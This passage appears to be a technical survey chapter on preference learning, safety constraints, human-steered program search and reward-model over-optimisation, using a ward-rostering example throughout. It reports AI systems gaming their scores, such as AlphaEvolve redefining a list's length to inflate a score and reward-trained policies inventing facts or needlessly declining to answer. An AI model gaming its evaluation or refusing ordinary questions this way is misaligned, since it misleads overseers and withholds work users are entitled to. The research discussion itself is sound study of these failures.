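Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to train language models. The researchers collected separate judgements of which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. They trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second, then maximised helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below zero. But Safe RLHF can't guarantee that the trained policy will stay within that limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test that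 can reject the policy.

They first set aside some of the prompts. During training on the rest, they require the average cost plus a safety margin to stay within the limit, which makes the policy more likely to pass later. They then run the policy on the *m* prompts they set aside and calculate an upper bound on its average cost:

upper bound = average cost + *t* · *s*/√*m*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the costs, and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the accepted risk of error. The method releases the policy only if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the original model.

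Suppose the average cost on 100 test prompts is −0.5, the standard deviation is 4, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error. The bound is −0.5 + 1.29 × 0.4 = 0.02, so the policy fails, although its measured average is within the limit. With the same average, standard deviation and accepted risk on 400 prompts, the bound is −0.24 and the policy passes.

The guarantee is that, at most 10% of the time, the method releases a policy whose true average cost is above the limit. It applies only to the average, so individual answers can still have a high cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and that the sample average is roughly normally distributed.

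A more basic problem is that "cost" here means the cost model's estimate. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues drop these terms and use only the Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't fix a zero point for either costs or rewards, so the comparisons alone don't establish that zero separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Adding 5 to every cost would leave this loss unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure.

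Chittepu and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF on language models with up to 3 billion parameters. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged their policy more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged their policy more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. In 30 further trials, the method never released a policy that exceeded the limit. This result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, which the guarantee allows. Every policy in these trials passed the final test, so they provide little evidence about how well the test rejects bad policies.

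### When a cost model underestimates rare disasters

A cost model can rank solutions perfectly and still misestimate their average cost. Suppose nine rosters in ten cause no harm and the tenth causes 20 units, for an average of 2. A model that assigns the tenth roster a cost of 5 and the others 0 ranks them all correctly but estimates an average of 0.5. If the limit on average harm is 1, a policy that produces these rosters would pass under the model's estimate while causing twice the permitted harm.

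Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that this is common in robotics, where one accident often leads to others. For example, a robot is more likely to be in danger just after it hits an obstacle. They find that Bradley–Terry models tend to learn a symmetric distribution of costs and so underestimate the worst cases.

Their remedy uses comparisons between solutions and a label of safe or unsafe for each one. Ordinary training pushes the cost of unsafe solutions above zero, but their method pushes it above a higher value, *δ*, which stretches the upper end of the scale. The loss for an unsafe solution changes from −log σ(*c*) to −log σ(*c* − *δ*). During policy training, they label small batches of new behaviour and adjust *δ* until the predicted share of unsafe cases matches the labelled share.

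The table shows results for two simulated robot tasks. RLSF is an earlier method that learns to classify behaviour as safe or unsafe.

| Source of the cost | Reward on Goal | Cost on Goal (limit 20) | Reward on Button | Cost on Button (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 4.3 |
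| Li, Ruan and Geng's method | 23.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 37.5 |

The ordinary model exceeded the limit on five of six such tasks, while the new method stayed within it on all six. The new labels also mattered, since the cost on Goal was 22.7 without them. Setting *δ* too high made the robot overcautious. The method assumes that people label behaviour without mistakes, which is hard to believe given the repeated judgements described earlier.

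### Separating shared rules from personal taste

Operators who disagree about what makes a good roster may still agree about what is unacceptable. One manager wants fewer refusals and another wants less overtime, but neither would leave a new nurse alone at night. A system that could identify this shared rule could apply it on a new ward with different priorities.

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) model each person's utility as individual goals plus a shared penalty for anything unsafe. They prove that if the penalty is large enough, a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will rank every safe solution above every unsafe one. The penalty must exceed 2 × *L* × *R*, where *L* is the number of steps in a solution and *R* is the most that individual goals can add or subtract at each step. For a 28-day roster on which personal preferences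 move the score by up to 1 point a day, the penalty must exceed 56 points.

But the same reward model learns the majority's preferences. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model ranks everything the way that group does. With ten possible rosters, a share above 90% is always enough, and a smaller share may be enough. A ward that added this reward to its own goals would adopt the other managers' priorities along with the safety rule.

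Their alternative is to learn a collection of behaviours, each suited to one kind of user. For a new task, a second policy chooses among these behaviours at each step to maximise only the new task's reward. Since all the users avoid unsafe actions, the learned behaviours and combinations of them should too.

In six simulated robot environments, two versions of this method reduced safety violations to 2% and 3% of the level reached by policies that ignored safety. They earned 92% and 93% of the task reward of a method given the true safety rule. Adding the crowd's reward model to the task reward with equal weight reduced violations to 5% but earned only 82% of the reward. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, this method's results barely changed, while those of the combined reward fell sharply.

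Lin and Brown also tried a simpler approach, training a reward model on comparisons that reflected only safety. It did at least as well, reducing violations to 1% while earning 104% of the reference reward. If a ward can still choose its questions, it should ask "Is this roster acceptable?" separately from "Which do you prefer?" Separating the two afterwards is mainly useful for old data that mixes them. All the users in these experiments were simulated and shared the same safety rule by design. Adding random errors to their answers made the policies less safe.

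In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) look for shared rules in what people do. Their method, MOCI, sorts demonstrations into groups with similar preferences. For each option that nobody used, it then calculates how much more likely the observed behaviour would be if that option were forbidden. If the increase is above a threshold, MOCI forbids the option.

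One test of MOCI used paths across a grid, ten from a simulated walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. MOCI banned the water squares but also some dry squares that neither walker had visited. Over 50 runs on a similar task, it found 96% of the forbidden squares, and 87% of the squares it banned were actually forbidden. Treating all the walkers as one group gave 94% and 86%, so modeling their preferences separately hardly improved the bans.

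### Telling a prohibition from a strong dislike

MOCI's false bans reflect a general problem with inferring rules from behaviour. People avoid options they dislike as well as options they consider forbidden, and the observed choices can look the same in both cases. Banning any unused option makes the observed choices at least slightly more likely, because fewer alternatives remain. In MOCI, a threshold determines what counts as a ban, and Shah and colleagues cite a recommended range of 0.01 to 2. If the threshold is too low, the method bans squares that the walkers merely disliked.

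Suppose a manager has written 20 monthly rosters without ever using a split shift, in which a nurse works two short periods on the same day. If the manager were indifferent to split shifts and used one in a fifth of rosters, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be about 1%, so indifference is unlikely. But if the manager dislikes split shifts and uses one in only 5% of rosters, the chance is 36%. A system that started with equal probabilities for a ban and this dislike should now assign the ban a probability of 74%. Reaching 95% would take a total of 58 rosters without a split shift, or nearly five years.

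Choices are stronger evidence of a constraint when breaking it would have earned more reward. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers constraints from safe demonstrations by an expert whose goals are known. The software generates nearby alternatives that would have earned more reward and treats them as evidence of a constraint, since the expert would otherwise have chosen them. In simulated robot tasks, this method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that also needed examples of possibly unsafe behaviour.

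The system can also create such situations on purpose. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose start and end points that lead the demonstrator close to the part of a boundary where the system's estimate is least certain. Their method located hidden obstacles more accurately than choosing the points at random, in simulation and on a real robot arm. On the ward, the system could ask the manager to plan a week in which two experienced nurses are away and a split shift would solve the problem.

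Even then, a refusal only gives a lower bound on how much the manager values a rule. If the manager pays for ten extra hours of overtime to avoid a split shift, avoiding it is worth at least 1 point, but it may be worth 2 points or 200. Repeated refusals can't prove that a rule is absolute, although a single deliberate exception is enough to show that it isn't. The system should therefore ask directly whether any gain would justify a violation. People may answer a hypothetical question too firmly, though, and a manager who says "never" may accept a split shift when three nurses are ill.

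Until the manager has answered, the system can treat the rule as a soft constraint, with a penalty larger than any gain the manager has turned down to keep the rule. If a roster breaks the rule but gains more than the penalty, the system should show it to the manager before using it. In most months there will be no such roster, and the soft constraint will produce the same roster as a ban.

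## Steering a search with people's judgements

A reward model and a set of constraints describe a good roster but not how to find one. A month of shifts has too many combinations to check them all, so a search can spend hours varying a poor idea when the ward manager already knows a better one.

### Where a person can step in

The options are easiest to see in an evolutionary search over programs, where a language model proposes edits and a separate program scores the results. On the ward, the goal would be to find a program that turns the staff list and leave requests into a roster.

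*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such systems share. The system keeps a population of programs and repeatedly picks one or more as parents, usually favouring those with high scores. The language model edits a parent or combines ideas from two. The scoring program then runs the new version, perhaps on last year's staffing data, and the system adds it to the population with its score. Many systems divide the population into islands that evolve separately, which helps keep the programs varied.

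A person can step in at six points:

| Point in the search | What the ward manager could do |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Supply the method the ward uses now as the first program |
| Scoring function | Add a penalty for empty shifts |
| Choice of what to extend | Pick a program with a middling score because it shares weekends fairly |
| Instruction for the next change | Write "Fill the night shifts first" |
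| Pruning | Stop the search from extending a program that relies on split shifts |
| Stopping | End the run once the rosters are good enough to use |

An instruction shapes one new program and its descendants, while a new scoring function affects every later comparison. An engineer who changes the scoring function has to rescore the existing programs because their old scores can't be compared with the new ones.

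What experts ask for at the start can greatly affect the results of a search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes work with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. One problem was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central sphere in a high-dimensional space. AlphaEvolve did better when experts asked for a program that kept improving an arrangement within a time limit than when they asked for the arrangement itself.

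### A week of steering with EvoMaestro

Most of these systems run without human input once started, but EvoMaestro displays the growing family tree of programs and lets an expert intervene during the run. With Suggest, the expert picks a parent and writes an instruction for the next edit, optionally starting from an AI-written draft. Merge combines two chosen programs into a new one. Ban stops the search from using a program as a parent again. The expert can let the search run freely, make it pause between generations or advance it one program at a time.

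For Merge, EvoMaestro recommends five partners. It rescales each candidate's quality and its dissimilarity from the chosen program to run from 0 to 1, then calculates:

recommendation score = *λ* × dissimilarity + (1 − *λ*) × quality

By default, *λ* is 0.6. Excluding two small bonuses, an excellent program with a similar approach (quality 1, dissimilarity 0.2) scores 0.52, while a decent one with a different approach (quality 0.6, dissimilarity 0.8) scores 0.72. The formula doesn't measure whether two ideas would work well together, so the expert still has to compare them.

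One of the paper's co-authors, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days on a programming contest task, which involved routing traffic through a large computing cluster. The first 92 programs evolved automatically, and the best scored about 44,000. The student noticed that the leading programs finished within 20 seconds, although the rules allowed 50. He used Suggest to tell the model to keep searching until just before the limit, and the resulting program scored 44,500.

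After four more programs, he merged the earlier leader with one that spread traffic differently, and the result scored 45,000. He also banned a program whose lineage had become complicated for little gain. Between interventions he often set a budget, such as 20 new programs, and let the search run. He intervened less as the week went on, and the best of more than 200 programs scored 45,800.

That is a rise of about 4%, but the demonstration did not include a run without the expert's steering, so nobody knows how much of the rise was due to him. Scores were already improving before he intervened, and the search might have found the unused time by itself. The winning program was number 144, so the last 50 or more programs brought no improvement, which is relevant to deciding when to stop a search.

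Liang and colleagues also compared EvoMaestro with the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, in a study with 12 engineers and graduate students. Participants spent 25 minutes with each tool, working on drone routes with one and on assigning computing tasks to servers with the other. Both searches started with about 50 existing programs.

Participants rated EvoMaestro an average of 6.20 for understanding and 6.31 for usability on seven-point scales, compared with 4.65 and 4.61 for ShinkaEvolve. Median workload was 3.08 with EvoMaestro and 4.25 with ShinkaEvolve, with the largest difference in frustration. Participants felt about equally successful with both tools.

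The study measured understanding, workload and steering, not the quality of the final programs. A later section considers whether human involvement improves results. The steering ratings have no baseline to compare against, because people using ShinkaEvolve could only write down the changes they would have made. Three of the twelve participants had also taken part in the interviews that shaped EvoMaestro's design. The study does support the claim that experts can follow such a search more easily with a better display. They rated EvoMaestro slightly higher for showing where to intervene (a median of 6.5) than for helping them intervene well (6.0).

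### Repairing the score

Good steering won't help much if the scoring function rewards the wrong thing. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. Each experiment needed a problem description, a starting program and a scoring function, and an AI assistant helped write all three.

One common problem was a score that didn't guide the search. A mathematician wanted to slice every edge in a geometric problem with a small number of hyperplanes, which are flat surfaces in many dimensions. AlphaEvolve easily found the obvious answer, but the score didn't show whether its attempts with fewer hyperplanes were getting closer to slicing every edge. The mathematician asked about partial credit, though slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the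 AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete answers but still favour complete ones.

Giving partial credit would also help with the ward roster. Suppose a roster has 84 shifts to fill, and the score is 1 if they are all filled and 0 otherwise. A program that fills 83 shifts and one that fills 40 both score 0. If the score instead falls by 5 points for every empty shift, the first program scores 215 points higher, and the search can favour it when choosing which programs to improve. The final roster must still have no empty shifts. One mathematician kept a similar check by tracking the best score among solutions with no violations.

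AlphaEvolve also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In one experiment, it created a new type of list and redefined what its length meant, so a score based on length no longer measured the list's real contents. A roster program could do something similar by marking every leave request as withdrawn. AlphaEvolve's interface included an AI critic that checked for known loopholes before each run. It caught many, but new ones appeared during the search, and one mathematician said that runs that seemed to be going well often relied on cheating.

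The mathematicians dealt with this by restarting. They ran a quick test of the scoring function and a short experiment, looked at the results and corrected the objective. They committed to a run of several days only after several such rounds. They rarely read the programs, which could be over a thousand lines long, and relied on score charts, pictures and the mathematical objects the programs produced. A ward manager would likewise learn more from a few finished rosters than from the code that made them.

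Frequent restarts left people with dozens of nearly identical experiments they struggled to tell apart. The assistant also sometimes damaged the rest of the scoring code when someone asked it to change one function. Each restart should therefore save the old scoring function, the new one and a sentence explaining the change.

Several participants published papers on their findings, so the process produced useful mathematics. But the researchers work for the company that built AlphaEvolve, and the study didn't test whether another way of working would have done as well. The participants also had no strict limits on computing time, so they could restart much more freely than most users could.

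### Choosing which solutions to show

In those experiments, a program could calculate the score, but on the ward part of the score depends on the manager's opinion, and the manager can judge only a few rosters. The system may learn little from asking about the rosters with the highest predicted scores.

*Preference-based Bayesian optimisation* keeps a probability distribution over utility, which describes how good each roster might be. It asks a person to compare the pair of rosters whose better member has the highest expected utility, updates the distribution after the answer, and repeats. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this rule for choosing the pair, though researchers had already combined Bayesian optimisation with comparisons.

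Suppose the system knows that ten hours of overtime costs 1 point but thinks the penalty for a refused leave request is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1. The three rosters from earlier would then score:

| Roster | Score if the penalty is 0.4 | Score if the penalty is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | −7.0 | −5.5 |
| B | −4.4 | −5.0 | −4.7 |
| C | −4.2 | −6.0 | −5.1 |

For each pair, the system takes the better score under each penalty and averages the two:

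- A and B: (−4.0 − 5.0) / 2 = −4.5
- B and C: (−4.2 − 5.0) / 2 = −4.6
- A and C: (−4.0 − 6.0) / 2 = −5.0

It therefore shows the manager A and B, although A has the lowest average. A is best if refusals matter little, and B is best if they matter a lot. Comparing B with C would also help separate the two penalties, but B and C have closer scores, so the manager would be more likely to make a mistake.

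The rule doesn't select rosters just because their scores are uncertain. A roster with no overtime and 12 refusals would score either −4.8 or −12, a far wider range than any other roster's. But B scores higher under both penalties, so pairing the two gives −4.7, no better than B alone.

If the manager picks B, the probability of the higher penalty rises to 69%, as calculated earlier for *β* = 1. The answer reduces the added value of having both A and B to choose from, rather than B alone, from 0.20 points to about 0.13. The system should stop asking questions once the expected benefit of another one is smaller than the cost of the manager's time.

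A real system considers more than two possibilities. It usually represents utility with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions in which similar solutions tend to have similar utilities. An answer about one roster therefore changes the estimates for others like it. If two solutions have expected utilities *m*₁ and *m*₂, the expected utility of the better one is:

*m*₂ + *Δ* · Φ(*Δ*/*s*) + *s* · φ(*Δ*/*s*)

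Here *Δ* is *m*₁ − *m*₂, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. A larger *s* raises the result, so an uncertain solution can be selected alongside a safer one.

The best question to ask is the one that most improves the system's final recommendation, but finding it directly is slow. Lin and colleagues proved that their rule finds such a question when the person never makes mistakes. When the person does make mistakes, the expected improvement is below the best error-free value by at most about 0.43 times the noise level in the model of the person's answers.

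The method was designed for problems where each trial is slow, such as testing a change to a website. It uses one model to predict what a design will do and another to predict how much the person will like the result, so it can ask the person about results that nobody has produced yet. In simulated tests with a 10% error rate, its rule for choosing questions did at least as well as the alternatives when it considered only results that seemed achievable. When it considered every combination within broad limits, it wasted questions on results that no design could produce.

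The approach can also use written feedback. In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads everything the person has written and predicts which of two results they would prefer. The system treats these predictions as noisy comparisons, fits a Gaussian process to them and uses it to choose the next designs. If the manager writes "I'd accept 30 hours of overtime to avoid most refusals", the language model can use that to judge dozens of pairs.

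Across ten test problems, one written message per round could match or outperform 8 to 16 comparisons, especially early on. The advantage over methods based on comparisons and ratings shrank in later rounds. Asking the language model to choose between pairs worked better than asking it for numerical scores. When the model proposed the designs itself, its first attempts were good on some problems but improved little afterwards.

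These results probably overstate how much a real manager's message would help. Another language model played the manager and had a written description of the true utility function, which a real manager wouldn't have.

A system can also show more than two solutions at once. *qEUBO* (2023) extends the rule to larger sets and reports a substantial benefit. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of giving feedback. In the study, conducted in 2022, 360 people guided a system that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. Lists took longer per round than pairs, but people spent about as long on each item. The researchers recommend letting people rank several options and show how far apart they are.

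Another method deliberately shows people varied designs. *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (2024) describes a search that stopped three times and showed the person three designs each time. One best matched the preferences the person had expressed so far, and the other two represented different parts of the population. People could save a design, remove it or freeze a part they liked so that it would appear in other designs. The nine participants rated freezing the most useful of these actions, at 7.4 out of 8.

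### Fatigue, narrowing and interruptions

People get tired of judging solutions, and their answers then become less reliable. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) argues that comparing pairs is much less tiring than judging a whole population at once. But many comparisons still take time. In pilot studies by Lin and colleagues, data scientists at Meta took an average of 8 to 13 seconds per comparison. At that rate, 75 comparisons would take 10 to 16 minutes, which is manageable once but probably not every hour.

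Faster answers in the logs can be a sign of fatigue or of progress. *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to minimize user's fatigue in IEC* (2008) points out that people may look at solutions for less time because they are bored or because the search is close to a very good answer. In Xing's data, people took longer on near-ties, so if the rosters are becoming more alike and the manager is still speeding up, fatigue is the more likely explanation.

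The system can check for fatigue by repeating an earlier pair and adding one with an obvious difference. An alert manager should usually answer the repeated pair the same way and get the obvious one right. More skipped questions, or a growing tendency to pick whichever roster appears on the left, would also suggest fatigue. The system should then suggest a break and give the latest answers less weight.

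An operator can also narrow the search too early around a familiar idea. For example, a manager who likes rosters that repeat every four weeks might suggest improvements to programs that produce them, merge those programs with one another and ban the rest. The score may keep rising for a while, which makes the narrowing hard to notice.

The family tree shows the loss of diversity sooner. A growing share of new programs descends from one ancestor, their descriptions become more alike, and eventually the best score stops rising. EvoMaestro works against this by preferring to merge dissimilar programs. The ward could also leave one island unsteered and let no programs move into it. That would preserve other ideas and give a rough comparison with the steered search.

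Automatic rules for choosing questions can have a related problem. *qEUBO* compares its rule with one based on expected improvement, which does well at first but may never close the gap between its recommendation and the best solution. The *qEUBO* rule closes that gap on average as the number of questions grows. A warning sign in the logs would be a run of nearly identical pairs while the system is still uncertain about other promising solutions.

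Interrupting someone for an answer can do more harm than the answer does good. Dutta and colleagues cite research that lists interruptions among the main ways AI tools reduce people's productivity. Pausing also slows the search. One that produces a program every two minutes would produce 90 fewer if it waited three hours for the manager. The search should usually continue and apply the answer when it arrives, unless the answer could change the scoring function or rule out most of the current work.

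In simulations by Lin and colleagues, asking all 75 questions in one session gave final results that were statistically indistinguishable from those of three sessions of 25. Their method could ask about results the search hadn't reached yet, which may explain why early questions were enough there but not in the Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues. A method that could ask only about results already seen did much better with several sessions.

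The timing of questions matters too. The software architecture search ran for a third of its generations before the first stop, so that people had reasonable designs to judge. It had no stops in the last sixth, so that their judgements had time to take effect. In a run of 60 generations, the first question would come after generation 20 and the last by generation 50.

Finding wasted interruptions requires logs of when the search paused, when the person answered and what changed. Long waits and pauses where the person had nothing to say are easy to spot. In the architecture study, people gave no preference in 18 of 81 evaluations, some because they were unsure and others because they wanted to see what the search would do by itself. An engineer can also remove one answer from the record and recalculate the system's next choice. If removing answers rarely changes the choice, the system is asking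 too often or asking the wrong questions.

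## Deciding how hard to optimise against a learned score

A system that can draft 16 rosters can usually draft 16,000, and the highest learned score rises as the pool grows. But the score is an estimate, and a larger pool gives the search rosters with larger scoring errors to pick from. *Over-optimisation* is the stage when the learned score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) says that optimising against a fixed reward model almost always raises its score, but that the output usually gets better by people's real preferences only for an initial period.

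### Why strong selection picks errors

Suppose a roster's learned score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts has a learned score 2.50 points above a random draft's, but its true quality is only 1.25 points higher. Selecting by true quality would have gained 1.77 points on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule: the real share of the gain in learned score is the variance of true quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error.

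Errors of this kind reduce the gain from selection, but they don't make the result worse. With 1,000 drafts, the real gain in this example rises to 2.29. True quality can fall only if the score becomes less reliable as the search reaches unfamiliar outputs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimisation itself causes this by changing the outputs, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

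The ward manager may have compared only rosters that share weekends fairly, in which case the score does not penalise unfair ones. A search through thousands of drafts could then find a roster that saves 20 hours of overtime by making the same four nurses work every weekend. A hand-written score can have similar gaps, as the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve discovered.

### Picking the best of *n*

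*Best-of-n* sampling draws *n* solutions from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The policy doesn't change, but the procedure behaves like a new policy that produces high-scoring solutions more often. Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far this new policy is from the original. The same measure appears in the objective behind DPO.

To calculate the distance, let *u* be the fraction of the policy's solutions that score below a given one. Picking the best of *n* makes that solution *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the solutions picked gives:

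distance = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For 16 drafts, the distance is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. The true distance is smaller when the policy often repeats itself. If it produced only rosters A and B, equally often, the best of 16 would almost always be whichever roster scores higher, and the distance would be about log 2, or 0.69.

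Gao and colleagues measured what happens to true quality as this distance grows. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so they treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those. For best-of-*n*, the true reward followed:

true reward = *d* · (*a* − *b* · *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the distance, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and its training data. The reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which takes about 148 samples to reach.

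| Samples (*n*) | Distance in nats | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak. In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the best possible gain with about a ninth as many drafts as the peak requires, so a team that doesn't know where its peak is should choose a small *n*.

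Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, *d* · (*a* − *b* · log *d*), but moved the policy much further for the same gain, so a distance limit set for best-of-*n* doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

### What later work changed

The 2022 law is dated, since it came from GPT-3 models and reward models with at most 3 billion parameters, but the basic pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning version of the law also fits DPO and related methods. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting harder on an imperfect score must eventually lower true quality, and introduces HedgeTune, a method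 for finding how hard to select.

The original experiments didn't produce a clear rule for the amount of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, or the permitted distance, whichever is smaller. They then trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The best true reward followed the predicted curve closely, even when noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log *M* rather than its square root fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

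If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. The permitted distance should also grow with log *M*. For best-of-*n*, the theory implies that ten times as many comparisons justify roughly three to ten times as many samples.

Optimising too hard against a learned score doesn't always make true quality fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies by reinforcement learning with a standard penalty for moving away from the original policy. True quality levelled off while the learned score kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the rise in the learned score did not correspond to any gain in true quality. A team that stops only when true quality falls could miss this plateau.

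More data helped here too. When the researchers picked the best of 64 answers, the unsupported share of the gain was 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 17% with those trained on 80,000.

The errors a policy exploits depend on the reward model. Wang and colleagues compared two equally accurate reward models trained on the same comparisons. One gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and companies in at least 97% of tests. The other gave higher scores to a show of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Accuracy on a fixed test wouldn't have revealed either problem.

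### Training, stopping and refreshing

Once optimising against a reward model no longer improves the policy, further progress requires a better reward model. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests a way to improve the reward model during training. Ye and Benton train the policy against a *proxy*, a cheap reward model that stands in for an expert, and stop when the expert's scores for the policy's outputs fall. They then collect new written feedback on the policy's current outputs, update the proxy and continue training.

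The experiments covered two settings. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and then scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy started as the same model as the policy.

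Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. It raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton then measured how much of this gain they could recover with fewer expert judgements:

| How the proxy learned to grade | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's grading instructions alone | 8% | 39% |
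| From prompts based on feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on smaller sets of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on the largest set of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For the prompting method, the expert model wrote a rubric from ten graded examples. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics, kept the three that agreed best with the expert, and averaged their scores. Almost all the improvement came before the first update. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the original instructions. Putting graded examples in the prompt was mostly less effective, although giving the proxy separate examples for each story topic also recovered about 35%.

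Fine-tuning taught the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole assessment. The smallest story run started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 every 500 training steps. The first batch had to be large because training on only a few critiques made the proxy agree less with the expert than it did before fine-tuning.

The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A proxy trained on critiques without the expert's scores did as well as one trained on both. But with a proxy trained on scores alone, using as many judgements as the largest run, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the policy soon exploited new errors. Written reasons didn't help on NVIDIA's fixed test, so critiques may help most when a policy is being optimised against the reward model.

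The researchers tried having the expert judge the outputs on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most, or those on which the proxy disagreed most with the expert. Neither method beat random selection. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a similar result from 2022 for outputs on which several reward models disagreed. These results weaken the case for asking the manager about such rosters first, at least when the reward model is a large network.

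Ye and Benton also trained new story policies from scratch with the proxies from different rounds. Training with the second- or third-round proxy recovered the whole gain, but training with the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not. This supports collecting feedback on current outputs, although the later proxies were also trained on more critiques in total.

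The study's main limitation is that it used a stronger language model in place of a human expert. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 critiques in the smallest story run would take a person 500 hours. A human expert might also be less consistent than the model. The study covered two tasks, with only one or two runs of each method.

### Penalties, ensembles and random checks

Instead of refreshing the reward model, a team can try to slow over-optimisation. The most common method is a KL penalty, the *λ* term in the objective from which DPO is derived, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the true reward available at a given distance from that starting point.

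More recent results are mixed. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found clear benefits from a penalty in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on everyday requests and stopped each run early. It beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. The penalty made a much larger difference when a weak language model graded a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy started at 37.5%, fell to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one.

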